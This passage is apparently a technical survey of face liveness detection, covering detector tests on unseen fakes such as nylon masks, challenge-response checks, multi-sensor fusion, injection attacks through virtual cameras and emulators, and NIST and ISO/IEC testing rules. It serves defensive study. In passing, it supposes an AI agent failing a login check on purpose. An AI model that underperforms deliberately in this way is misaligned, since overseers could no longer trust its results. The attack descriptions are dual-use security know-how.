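All four standard collections contain prints and replays, so a detector trained on three of them can do well on the fourth without being tested on a new kind of attack. According to *Look Locally Infer Globally* (2020), methods based on the assumption that every fake is a print or a replay generalise badly to other kinds. In one of its examples, the attacker wears paper glasses, so the only sign of a fake is around the eyes and the rest of the face is real skin.

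In a leave-one-species-out test, a detector is tested on a kind of fake that was left out of its training data. Yusuf and colleagues ran this test on SiW-Mv2. Their detector had an average error of 3.36%, and they list 9.40% for MD-FAS, a detector from 2022. But MD-FAS did better on attempts to obscure the face, with an error of 1.30% compared with 12.49% for the newer detector. On prints, the detector from Ibrahim and colleagues had an error of 9.88%, while the one from Yusuf and colleagues had 0.19%. An unfamiliar fake may happen to share a trace with the fakes in the training data, and different detectors learn different traces.

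A stronger test uses a type of fake that was in no collection when the detectors were developed. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 masks from an Etsy seller, each with a person's face printed on stretchy nylon. People wore the masks over their faces and on the backs of their heads, and mannequins wore them too. The group used an iPhone 11 Pro to collect 51,218 attack images and 3,760 images of 100 honest users. They then tested five existing detectors without retraining them, using four versions of each detector, each trained on a different set of three public collections.

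The table below gives each detector's equal error rate (the error at the threshold where APCER equals BPCER) on the nylon masks. For comparison, the second column gives its average error on the standard four-collection test, as listed by Ibrahim and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. FLIP was also trained on a fifth collection for that test.

| Detector | Standard test | Mask on the face | Mask on the back of the head | Mask on a mannequin's face |
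|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 3.01% | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% |
| GAC-FAS | 6.52% | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% |
| CF-PAD | 11.57% | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% |
| LMFD | 13.47% | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% |
| DGUA | not listed | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% |

CF-PAD did much worse than FLIP and GAC-FAS on the standard test but much better on masks worn over the face. A buyer who chose a detector by its standard score would have picked one of the weaker ones for detecting these masks. GAC-FAS's results also varied greatly with its training data. On worn masks, the standard deviation of its error across its four versions was 20.82 percentage points, larger than the average error.

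Three of the five detectors made more errors on a mask worn on the back of the head than on one worn normally, even though a person would find a face there bizarre. Manasa and colleagues suggest that a mask stretched over a face has uniform blur and lost detail, while hair and odd angles make the back of the head more variable.

The nylon results don't isolate the effect of the new fake, because the phone and the office were also new to the detectors. The honest users were all Asian and about half were women, whereas 26 of the 28 masks showed men, from several ethnic groups. These differences may explain some of the detectors' errors or successes. The equal error rate is also calculated at a threshold chosen using the test scores, so a bank encountering the masks for the first time would probably do worse.

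In the ASVspoof challenges, the main contest in fake-voice research, teams build detectors that distinguish genuine speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. The organisers include attacks in the test set that are absent from the training data, so a team can't win just by learning the quirks of particular speech generators. In 2019, the training data for synthetic and converted speech came from six systems and the test data from 13, of which 11 were new. In ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, none of the 16 attacks in the test set appeared in training.

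### Making features the same across collections

Many researchers have tried to remove information about the recording laboratory from the features a detector learns. The most direct method trains a second network to predict from those features which collection a picture came from, while also training the detector to make that prediction harder. If this works, the features still separate live faces from fakes but contain little information about where the pictures came from.

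Ramachandra and colleagues used this technique for their smart glasses. They used nine groups of pictures, based on properties such as brightness and blur, instead of separate collections. After training on walkers, their detector rejected 38.37% of honest users in the car. That share rose to 57.89% when they left out the parts of the training that used these groups. The technique helped, but the detector still rejected too many honest users for any border post to use it.

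The approach assumes that the differences among the training collections resemble those the detector will encounter later, but three collections of prints and replays give it little information about nylon masks. The approach also assumes that evidence of an attack can be separated from the recording conditions, which isn't always possible. Blur, for example, can come from a moving camera or from rephotographing a photograph, so a network that learns to ignore it may lose a useful clue. GAC-FAS is one of these methods, and its results on the nylon masks suggest that features that are stable across familiar collections won't necessarily work on a new type of attack.

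### Starting from a large pretrained network

A pretrained network may already represent the difference between paper, glass and skin, and so need only a few thousand fake faces to learn the rest. Results on the standard test support this idea. Zhang and colleagues list an average error of 5.43% for CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, after ordinary further training on fake faces. The best earlier method in their comparison, GAC-FAS, had an average error of 6.52%.

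Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested how much the pretraining contributes. They first showed single pictures to 16 open chat models that accept images and asked each for a score between 0 (an attack) and 1 (a real person). The best had an average error of 31.1%, and several were no better than guessing. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack, so a good result on one collection did not guarantee a good result on another.

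They then trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing parts of 30 pretrained models, leaving those parts unchanged. InternViT-6B had the best average, with an error of 1.6% on familiar collections and 32.0% on unfamiliar ones. Adjusting a small number of weights inside the networks helped more, lowering the best error on unfamiliar collections to 19.8%.

Model size was a poor guide to performance. After this adjustment, InternViT-6B, with 5.5 billion parameters, fell to 26th of 30, while a network with 0.32 billion rose from 14th to first. A chat model that the group trained on questions and answers about fakes did slightly better on unfamiliar collections, at 17.2%, but a full chat model took about 264 times as long per picture as an image network alone.

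These results may even overstate how well the pretrained models work. CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack are public, and Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues can't rule out that the pretraining data included images from them. The tests also covered only print and replay attacks. On the other hand, the tests used single frames, so the detectors couldn't use blinking or other motion.

The detector with the lowest error on the standard test shows why a pretrained network may still depend on the kinds of attack in its training data. Zhang and colleagues cut pictures of live and fake faces into small patches and looked for recurring patterns in CLIP's response to them. They then trained their detector to locate 15 such patterns for each class. The patterns included paper edges, fold lines and holes cut for the eyes. These signs of a printed photograph probably help when the camera changes, but a nylon mask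 need not have paper edges or fold lines.

### Modelling genuine faces and flagging the rest

Attackers keep inventing new fakes, while live faces stay much the same. A detector might therefore learn what live faces have in common and treat any large departure as an attack. *Learning Generalized Spoof Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2020) explicitly assumes that live samples share properties that fakes lack. Its network outputs a map of suspicious traces, which must be blank for every live face but can take any form for a fake.

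In the strict version, called one-class detection, the detector trains only on genuine faces. Ibrahim and colleagues use a looser version that also trains on attacks. Their network turns each face into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length one. Another arrow stands for a typical live face. If z is the list for the picture and c the list for the typical face, the suspicion score is the distance between the tips of the two arrows:

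d = ‖ z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖ ‖

The score is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes the scores of live faces below 0.5, an angle of about 29 degrees, and those of fakes above 1.6, about 106 degrees. A separate branch is trained to classify the type of attack, but its training can't change the features that both branches share, which keeps the details of known attacks from affecting how the model represents a live face.

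The complete system had an average error of 9.09% on the standard test, better than many earlier methods but well behind the 3.74% of Yusuf and colleagues. An ordinary live-or-fake classifier built on the same pretrained network had a higher average error, 10.85%, but a much lower error on Replay-Attack, 8.87% compared with 17.25% for the complete system. When Ibrahim and colleagues removed the attack branch and trained with the distance score alone, the average error was 14.16%. Measuring the distance from a typical face therefore gave no advantage by itself, and the system needed information about known attacks to beat the ordinary classifier's average error.

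Anomaly detection has a more basic problem, which is that it measures how unusual an input is rather than whether it is fake. A real customer can look unusual because she has a scar, heavy makeup or a lamp shining on one side of her face, while a sharp video of the account's owner replayed on a good screen looks ordinary because it shows a real face in normal light. If the customer's picture is further from the typical face than the replay is, no threshold can admit her and stop the replay. Attempts to detect tampering from unusual activity inside a language model have the same problem.

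More varied training data helps the detector accept honest customers, because with enough examples of scars, makeup and poor lighting, it learns that these are normal. But every addition also widens the range of pictures it accepts as genuine, and some fakes fall within the wider range. Unlike a customer, who has only her own face, an attacker can try several fakes and use the one that looks most ordinary.

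## Challenges, extra sensors and combined checks

An attacker can pick his most convincing fake in advance only if he knows what he will have to show the camera. An active check removes some of that knowledge by requiring something unpredictable, much as an evaluator might test a repaired login page with passwords she picks after the agent has finished. The usual protocol has four steps.

1. The bank's server picks a challenge at random, such as "turn your head to the left".
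2. The app presents the challenge and starts a clock.
3. The camera records the scene until the time runs out.
4. The server compares the recording with what a real face would have produced.

### Head turns, blinks and the odds of a replay

Suppose the server picks one of four head movements, three times in a row. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, so a video that the attacker prepared beforehand has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. Ten attempts would raise the chance to about 15%. With k equally likely options and n rounds, the chance per attempt is 1/kⁿ.

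This bound covers only attackers who can't react to the challenge. An attacker with four short clips of the victim, one for each movement, can wait for each instruction and play the right clip. More rounds don't stop him, so the check depends on the time limit, which has to be long enough for slow but honest customers. *Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection to blinks and head movements. People respond slowly and at different speeds, so a computer can produce a fake response just as quickly.

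Checking the movement more carefully didn't solve the problem either. Two earlier methods had the customer move the phone around her face, then compared the readings from the phone's motion sensors with the changing view in the video. According to Tang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues defeated both methods with virtual models of victims built from public photographs.

### Coloured light from the screen

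Face Flashing checks how light reflects off the customer's face, which takes practically no time, instead of waiting for the customer to react. The phone's screen flashes random colours, and the camera records the reflected light. With eight colours and ten flashes there are 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences, so a prepared video has less than a one in a billion chance of matching. Even if the server accepted up to two wrong colours out of ten, the chance would be only about 1 in 470,000.

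The check relies on a simple approximation for each colour:

recorded brightness = incoming light × share of light that the surface reflects

Suppose a patch of cheek reflects half of the red light that hits it. If the screen's red light drops from 100 to 40, the recorded brightness drops from 50 to 20. Both fall by a factor of 2.5, and they would do so whatever share the cheek reflected, so the software can work out how the light changed without knowing anything about the skin. Comparing two points under the same light instead shows how differently they reflect it, which depends on the texture and shape of the face.

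The timing check relies on the fact that an ordinary screen redraws itself line by line, 60 times a second, and the camera scans its picture in a similar way. Some flashes contain a band of a second colour, a quarter of the screen high, which takes a quarter of the redraw time, or 1/240 of a second, to draw. The software calculates which part of the picture the camera was scanning while the screen was drawing the band, and estimates the band's position from the colours there. If the light arrives late, the estimate is off. Tang and colleagues put the acceptable delay at half the band's drawing time, 1/480 of a second, or about two milliseconds.

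In those two milliseconds, the attacker has to capture the flash, calculate how it would look on the victim's face, and display the result. Even a screen that refreshes 240 times a second shows a new picture only every four milliseconds. When Tang and colleagues pointed a phone at a laptop that simply showed its own camera's view of the flashing phone, the laptop's delays were clearly longer than a mirror's.

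They collected 2,274 videos from 174 people and tested the shape check with the timing check switched off. It accepted none of 3,000 frames from screen replays and rejected 75 (2.5%) of 3,000 genuine frames. Accuracy was 99.83% for people standing still in steady light and 97.33% for people walking down a slope at night. The most violent shaking reduced accuracy to 60%.

A silicone mask avoids the timing problem because it reflects the flash as quickly as skin does. Tang and colleagues admit that such a mask may pass, though they suggest that its reflection at different wavelengths could reveal it. They also assume that the attacker hasn't compromised the device, which they say can't be taken for granted with a smartphone. An attacker who controls the phone might learn the colours in advance and prepare the right response.

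A challenge can also test the eye's response. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) describes a check that randomly varies a target's position and the brightness. A recording shows an eye following an earlier target, so its movements don't correlate with the new one. A live deepfake can follow the new target, but rendering adds to the eye's natural delay, and the check's penalty grows with the square of the deviation from that delay.

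### Real-time deepfakes

Head turns are a weak test of liveness against face-swapping software, because the victim's face copies the impostor's movements. Researchers therefore looked for movements that the software would render badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking a suspicious caller to turn his head to an oblique angle or press on his nose. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) added folding a shirt, spilling water and stroking one's hair. In its preliminary tests, a realistic live fake ran at 35 frames a second, with negligible distortion as long as the face faced the camera.

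Whether such challenges still work depends on the face-swapping software. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested two public tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Six volunteers each recorded six honest sessions and six with each tool, for a total of 108. The fakes used 24 victims' faces and entered the system through a virtual camera, so these were injection attacks. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then made five to nine random gestures. An existing deepfake detector, which had not been trained on either tool, scored the video.

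The detector separated fake from genuine sessions with an AUROC of 0.878 while people held still. Averaging its scores over all the gestures gave an AUROC of 0.988, but the results for single gestures were weaker.

| Gesture | AUROC, DeepFaceLive | AUROC, FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Head turn or lean | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Hand over part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
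| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single type of gesture came close to 0.988, so much of the improvement may come from averaging over a longer video. There was no equally long recording of people holding still for comparison.

Covering the face with a hand, a standard way to break a face swap, made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect. The tool was using an option that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them unaltered. That probably explains the result, but Firc and colleagues didn't run the tool with the option off. With only six volunteers and eight comparisons, the drop in detection could also be partly chance.

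Response time helped a little in distinguishing fake sessions from genuine ones. The median time to complete a gesture was 3.1 seconds for honest users, 4.0 with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion. The average time per session gave an AUROC of 0.732. Some of the delay came from the software and the virtual camera, so a faster computer might remove it.

The complete system, which combined several signals, accepted 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 honest sessions (11.1%). Firc and colleagues excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not count them, so the share of honest users who fail in practice could be higher.

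A video call offers another clue that doesn't require giving the caller instructions, because the person checking knows what the caller's screen shows. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, estimate where on that screen the caller's face is looking. They argue that current deepfakes don't reproduce the patterns that people's gaze follows during a conversation.

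### Depth, infrared and heat

A better camera can measure properties that a colour picture only hints at. One way to measure depth is to project dots onto the face from a point slightly to one side of the camera. The nearer the surface, the further each dot shifts in the picture:

shift = focal length × distance between projector and camera ÷ distance to the surface

If the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and the projector is 25 millimetres from it, a dot projected onto a nose 300 millimetres away shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot near an ear 400 millimetres away shifts by 37.5 pixels. On a tablet facing the camera, all the dots shift by the same amount, whatever video is playing.

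Apple's Face ID works on this principle. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the phone projects thousands of infrared dots to make a depth map and also takes a flat infrared picture. It randomizes the order of these captures and projects a pattern specific to the device, so the measurement is itself a kind of challenge.

Near-infrared cameras help detect replays because tablet screens emit hardly any near-infrared light. Thermal cameras record the heat a surface gives off, so a mask at room temperature stands out.

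George, Mostaani and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network*, measured how much each kind of camera contributes to detecting fakes. They recorded 72 people with two consumer devices, one for colour, depth and near-infrared and the other for heat. The collection has 347 genuine presentations and 1,332 attacks using more than 80 fakes, including prints, tablets, mannequin heads and silicone masks. They warmed the masks and mannequins with a blower to make detection harder. They trained the same kind of network on different combinations of channels, setting the threshold to reject 1% of genuine presentations in the development data.

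| Channels | Attacks accepted | Half total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grey picture | 65.65% | 32.82% |
| Depth | 11.77% | 6.04% |
| Near-infrared | 5.03% | 2.51% |
| Thermal | 3.14% | 1.85% |
| Grey, depth and near-infrared | 2.07% | 1.04% |
| All four | 0.60% | 0.30% |

The grey picture is a somewhat unfair baseline, because George and colleagues hadn't optimised the network for single channels. Another network had an error of 11.44% on the colour pictures, which is still far worse than near-infrared or heat alone. A later collection from the same group added short-wave infrared (Mostaani, George and colleagues, 2020).

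### Bkav's masks and the iPhone X

In November 2017, a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security firm Bkav released a video of a mask unlocking the phone. The mask cost about $150 and had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose, paper tape for skin and printed eyes. The magazine WIRED had tested its own masks earlier, and all of them failed, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. The security researcher Marc Rogers told WIRED that if the hack was real, the most surprising part was that printed eyes could fool the phone without moving (KQED, 2017).

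The doubts were mostly about how Bkav had set up the phone. Apple's *Facial matching security* explains that if a face narrowly fails to match and someone immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to its record of the owner's face. Someone could therefore get the phone to accept a mask by repeatedly showing it the mask and entering the passcode.

A Reuters reporter saw the mask work several times, according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017). But Bkav's vice president declined to register a face from scratch and try again, saying adjusting the mask could take up to nine hours. A thief wouldn't have that long to adjust it, since Face ID requires the passcode after five failed attempts.

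Bkav (2017) replied that it had never entered the passcode while making the mask. It also argued that a phone that had learned the mask would have accepted it from other angles, which this phone didn't. Two weeks later it showed a second mask, made of stone powder for about $200, with eyes printed from infrared images. This time the video showed the owner registering his face and the mask unlocking the phone immediately afterwards.

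The second video answers the main objection, but it comes from Bkav, which also sold smartphones. If the demonstration was genuine, the mask passed both of the phone's measurements at once, using a solid shape for the depth map and infrared prints for the flat picture.

### When combining scores helps

The simplest way to combine several sensors is to average their scores, a form of score fusion. In the invented example below, each sensor gives a score between 0 (fake) and 1 (genuine), and the bank accepts an average of 0.60 or more.

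| Presentation | Colour | Depth | Heat | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in poor light | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | accept |
| Tablet replay | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | reject |
| Cold silicone mask | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.55 | reject |
| Warmed silicone mask | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | accept (error) |

Colour alone, with the same threshold, would get all four wrong. The average correctly accepts the customer and rejects two of the fakes, because the sensors offset one another's mistakes. They do not do so for the warmed mask, which is accepted with a higher score than the customer.

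George and colleagues also tried averaging scores. With one set of hand-designed features, the errors were 18.50% for colour, 21.82% for depth, 6.26% for near-infrared and 12.48% for heat, and averaging the four scores reduced the error to 3.44%. With another set, averaging all four only reduced the error from 8.47% for heat alone to 7.54%, probably because the colour and depth scores were so poor.

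The arithmetic is clearest when an attack has to pass every sensor separately. Suppose each of three sensors misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same attack 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. In general, though, the chance is

P(all three miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

If whatever fools A also fools B and C, the last two terms are 1 and the system still misses 10% of attacks. Now suppose only 1% of attacks use a fake that fools all three sensors, and the sensors' errors on the rest are independent. If each sensor still misses 10% of attacks overall, the combined system misses about 1.1%, roughly ten times the rate expected if all errors were independent. Once attackers learn which fake passes, they will all use it, and the system will miss nearly every attack.

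Something like this happened when George and colleagues ran leave-one-species-out tests on their four-channel collection. The network missed at most 5.04% of attacks for six of the seven types, but 84.27% of attacks with paper glasses or glasses with fake eyes. The two systems that averaged scores missed 97.09% and 100% of those glasses attacks. In most channels the fake glasses looked much like ordinary prescription glasses, and the rest of the face was real, warm and solid, so the channels failed for the same reason and combining them gave little protection.

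A humanoid robot might defeat both challenges and depth sensors. Chen and Xu (2026), in *RoboFake*, point out that a robot's face has real depth, reflects light naturally and stays intact when a hand covers it. They predict that a robot able to perform the requested action will pass checks designed for live deepfakes, but haven't tested this. Although current robots don't look human, two of three liveness models missed every frame of a direct recording of a robot. The third caught every frame but also flagged 14% of human frames that had gone through similar video processing. Chen and Xu expect a pulse check to work better.

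### Time, failures and accessibility

Each additional check takes up honest customers' time. Face Flashing takes about three seconds. Six gestures take nearly 19 seconds at the speed of Firc and colleagues' volunteers, not counting the time spent holding each one. According to Microsoft's documentation, its passive check takes 12 seconds on average, or up to 20 when bright surroundings trigger the active check.

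Some users can't complete a challenge. The online handbook *Active Liveness Detection* warns that people who have facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease, or who have had a stroke, may be unable to make facial expressions. Biometric Update reports that Innovatrics, a biometrics company, is retiring a check in which users followed a dot with their eyes, because it didn't work for everyone. Fewer people completed the company's active checks than it wanted, but many of its customers needed some randomness to satisfy regulators.

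Amazon's check requires less of the user, who moves her face into an oval while the screen shows coloured light. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the colours comply with web accessibility guidelines, which limit flashing because it can cause seizures. Poor lighting, an awkward head position or a badly focused camera can lower a genuine user's score, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*.

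An alternative check and a second try are the obvious remedies, but both also help attackers. Face ID normally tests whether the user is looking at the phone, but Apple turns this test off when VoiceOver, its screen reader for blind users, is on. If a bank lets any applicant choose an easier check, an impostor can choose it too.

If attempts were independent, allowing three tries at the error rates from Firc and colleagues would cut the share of honest users rejected from 11.1% to about 0.1% but raise the share of successful attacks from 2.8% to about 8%. Honest users would probably benefit less than this, because a stiff neck or a dark room that causes one failure is likely to cause another.

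## Deepfakes, injected video and the security of the camera's data

Extra tries help an attacker most when repeating the attack takes little effort. Someone with a mask or tablet has to pose again each time, but someone who feeds video files into the bank's app can send one after another from the same computer. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who can push data into a system can repeat the attack in volume.

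### From the scene to the channel

An attacker can play a deepfake on a tablet in front of a real camera. The camera records the tablet as well as the face, so the picture may show moiré bands, glare and a flat surface. A virtual camera avoids these signs because it sends the attacker's file directly to the bank. An emulator, a program that imitates a whole phone, can send the same file and also makes the attacker's computer look like a phone.

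Kévin Carta, whom the French standards body AFNOR proposed to lead the international injection standard, thinks good liveness detection encouraged this change. According to Biometric Update's *vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, he explained that attackers are motivated to bypass the camera because the best systems easily recognise a screen. "Easily" may be too strong, since video replays were among the harder unfamiliar attacks for the detector from Yusuf and colleagues. But attackers still have reason to switch if injection is easier than fooling the camera, and in a remote check they own the camera.

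Whether a video is a deepfake and whether someone injected it are separate questions.

| | Shown to the camera | Fed in past the camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Real recording of the victim** | Old selfie video on a tablet | Old selfie video through a virtual camera |
| **Deepfake of the victim** | Face swap on a tablet | Face swap through a virtual camera |

A deepfake detector is little use against an old selfie video, because nothing in the recording is synthetic.

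### Injection methods and instruments

ISO/IEC's working draft of *Biometric data injection attack detection* divides an injection attack into a method, which is how the data enters, and an instrument, which is what the attacker feeds in. One group of methods uses a false component in place of the camera, such as a virtual camera or an emulator. The other keeps the real camera but replaces its data on the way to the rest of the system. Both are possible on a phone but easier on a computer.

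The draft's instruments range from untouched recordings to wholly artificial faces. The third column below is an inference from how each one works.

| Instrument | Example | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | A video from an earlier session | It can't respond to a new instruction |
| Combined recordings | Several clips of the victim | He needs a clip for every instruction |
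| Prepared fake | A deepfake made in advance | He has to guess the instructions |
| Live fake | A face swap during the check | The software has no time to correct its mistakes |
| Artificial sample | An AI-generated face | It still has to match the identity card |

To succeed, an attack instrument such as a deepfake must look natural to the detector, pass the system's quality checks and match the victim's stored picture. Detecting a virtual camera stops everything sent through it, even a perfect deepfake, while deepfake detection works however the deepfake arrives. The ISO/IEC draft recommends both defences, so that an attacker needs a convincing instrument and a working method of injecting it.

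The draft suggests that random challenges with more than a hundred possible sequences can prevent attacks prepared in advance. These tend to be the best fakes because the attacker has time to remove their flaws. Three head movements chosen from four options give only 64 sequences, but a fourth movement raises the number to 256. The server should choose the sequence and encrypt it, or the attacker could read or change it on his own device. He can still use a live face swap, which follows any instruction, so the bank depends on the swap having visible defects.

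The server can also challenge the camera instead of the customer. For example, it can tell the camera to change focus in a random pattern and check that the face blurs and sharpens at the right moments. On a phone, it can also compare movement in the video with the motion sensor's readings. A simple recording could not imitate either response, but software that controls the whole phone could in principle do so.

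### Protecting data from the camera to the server

A bank could combine attestation, signed capture and checks on the video in the following way.

1. The server sends the app a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The phone's security hardware signs a statement that contains this number and describes the device, its operating system and the app.
3. The app records the video. The phone calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the video changes, and signs the hash together with the random number.
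4. The server checks both signatures, calculates the hash again from the video it received, and compares the two.
5. The server examines the video for unexpected metadata, the wrong sensor noise and signs of a deepfake.

The random number prevents an attacker from sending an old video with its old, valid signature. The hash shows whether anyone changed the video after the phone signed it.

**Device and app attestation** assumes that the signing keys are secret and that the phone can reliably detect changes to its own software. Even if both assumptions hold, it shows only which software is running, not where the video came from. If someone replaces the camera's data before it reaches the app, a genuine app will pass on the false video.

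The protection that **signed capture** offers therefore depends on where the signing happens. A signature that the app requests covers whatever the app received, while a signature made inside the camera also protects the path from the camera to the app. Signing inside the camera assumes that nobody can extract the camera's key or feed false data into the part that signs.

Few banks can rely on such cameras. The experts in Biometric Update's report consider attestation in the camera's own software technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. The ISO/IEC draft states that, on existing devices, an application cannot be sure its data came from the trusted camera.

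**Metadata checks** examine information that accompanies the video, such as its resolution, frame rate and camera name. An unexpected resolution, for instance, can be evidence of injection. The checks work only if the attacker doesn't know which values the bank expects or can't reproduce them. Because the attacker controls the device that reports these values, the checks are better at catching careless attackers than skilled ones.

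**Sensor noise** is harder to imitate. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, and these differences remain much the same from one picture to the next:

recorded brightness = light × (1 + the pixel's deviation) + random noise

Suppose a pixel is 1% too sensitive and the light's brightness is 100. The pixel would record 101 without noise, but random noise of about 5 in either direction hides the difference. Averaging 100 frames of a steady scene reduces the noise to about 0.5, and the extra 1 becomes visible. Software can compare the pattern of these sensitivity errors across many pixels with earlier pictures from the same phone, or look for a patch, such as a swapped face, where the pattern is missing.

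This check assumes that compression hasn't destroyed the pattern and that the bank has earlier pictures for comparison, which it won't have for a new customer. A stolen selfie video also has a natural noise pattern throughout, but the pattern comes from the victim's phone.

**Server-side deepfake detection** runs where the attacker can't alter it. It relies on the fake leaving a trace the detector has learned to recognise, so it can fail on fakes made with new software for the same reasons a detector trained on prints can fail on nylon masks. For example, Firc and colleagues' detector made errors on output from two face-swapping tools it hadn't been trained on.

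Standards bodies have only begun to address how to compare such detectors. ISO/IEC's separate project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, covers testing and reporting, and its aims include making results comparable and repeatable.

### A valid signature on a picture of a screen

Suppose the camera signs every picture internally and nobody can steal its key. An attacker can still hold up a tablet playing a deepfake, and the camera will record the tablet and sign the picture. The signature will be valid because the camera did take that picture. Similarly, a signed security log would preserve the record of a login that an AI agent had failed on purpose.

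Signing still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to play the fake video on a tablet in front of the camera. He has to hide the screen's pixels and flatness, and he can no longer send thousands of files from one computer. But the bank then needs presentation attack detection (PAD) to recognise the tablet.

The invented figures below show what happens when an attacker can choose between a tablet attack and injected video. PAD stops 95% of tablet attacks and 40% of injected videos, some of which contain visible defects. Injection detection stops 90% of injected videos and no tablet attacks. The last row assumes that the two detectors make independent errors.

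| Defence | Tablet attacks that succeed | Injected videos that succeed | Success by the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD only | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Injection detection only | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Both | 5% | 6% | 6% |

Each detector looks useful when tested on its own kind of attack, but neither on its own protects the bank from an attacker who can switch to the other kind. A live deepfake with no visible defects would make the last row worse, because PAD would no longer stop any injected videos and 10% would succeed.

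### What NIST requires

NIST covers injection in SP 800-63A-4, its rules for checking the identity of people who open accounts (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, 2025). This version came out in July 2025 and replaced one from 2017. The rules are written for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them, and others may use them voluntarily.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. The following rules apply to remote checks that use video sessions, biometric capture or photographs of documents.

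| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the media | Use technical controls that increase confidence in a genuine sensor, such as detection of virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones | Authenticate the sensor or use device attestation |
| Signs of forgery | Analyse all submitted media for manipulation | Look for signatures of known deepfake tools, and include a passive check in every capture scenario |
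| Testing | Test the image-analysis software on available fakes and genuine media, record the types of fake and the share missed, and give this information to client organisations on request | Add manual reviews to catch the software's errors |
| Transmission | Use only authenticated protected channels | |
| Sessions with a human agent | Train agents to notice signs such as delays and inconsistent skin tone, and give the applicant random instructions | |

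NIST therefore requires some control on the source of the video but only recommends attestation, which is understandable while many cameras can't provide it. As a result, a provider can comply by searching for known virtual cameras, even though this search might miss an unfamiliar one.

NIST requires a system to accept fewer than 7% of impostor presentation attacks in a test under the ISO/IEC rules, but it sets no such limit for injected or forged media. A provider has to measure how many of these fakes its software misses, and the result depends on which fakes were "available" to the tester.

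One example of a random instruction, from NIST, is to move an object between the camera and the face. Covering the face didn't help Firc and colleagues' automatic detector detect FaceFusion deepfakes, though a trained agent might notice defects that the detector missed.

NIST acknowledges that matching the face to the document does not prevent injection, and that live capture and PAD give some protection but do not cover every case. Its advisory *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends combining active and passive PAD with protected channels, sensor authentication and analysis of incoming files.

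### How a laboratory tests injection detection

The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, published in November 2024, describes how to test a product against injected data. It applies to voices and fingerprints as well as faces. It excludes presentation attack tests, attacks at other points in the system, fakes that fail only because of poor quality, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips.

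The last exclusion matters because defences against injection methods usually depend on cryptography, according to ISO/IEC's draft, which builds on the European specification. A laboratory can see whether its attacks get through, but a pass does not show how well the manufacturer protects its keys.

The test begins with a document called the security target, which lists the threats the product should withstand and its defences against them. The evaluator checks this list, tries to inject data, and runs honest sessions to make sure the product doesn't simply reject everyone. The ISO/IEC draft calls for at least 300 honest sessions and recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them.

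The draft has three levels.

| Level | Minimum kinds of fake | Minimum injection methods | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a test centre |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 days |
| High | 15 | 3 | At least 30 days |

The basic level requires no injection tests, and the developer or test centre only states that the product meets technical requirements. CEN's working draft also required at least two injection methods at the substantial and high levels, and it asked for ten attack types at each. An attack type combines a method with a kind of fake, so two methods and five kinds of fake would have been enough. The ISO/IEC draft is stricter because it requires ten kinds of fake.

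A laboratory testing PAD normally reports the share of attacks accepted. In an injection test, the evaluator instead looks for one successful attack that they can reproduce at least once. This makes sense for digital attacks, because an attacker who has found a reliable method can use it repeatedly.

The evaluator then rates how difficult the successful attack was, with separate points for discovering it and for repeating it. The two attacks below are invented, but the points come from the ISO/IEC draft.

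| Criterion | Attack A: discovery + repetition | Attack B: discovery + repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 10 + 6 |
| Expertise | 2 + 2 | 5 + 4 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 |
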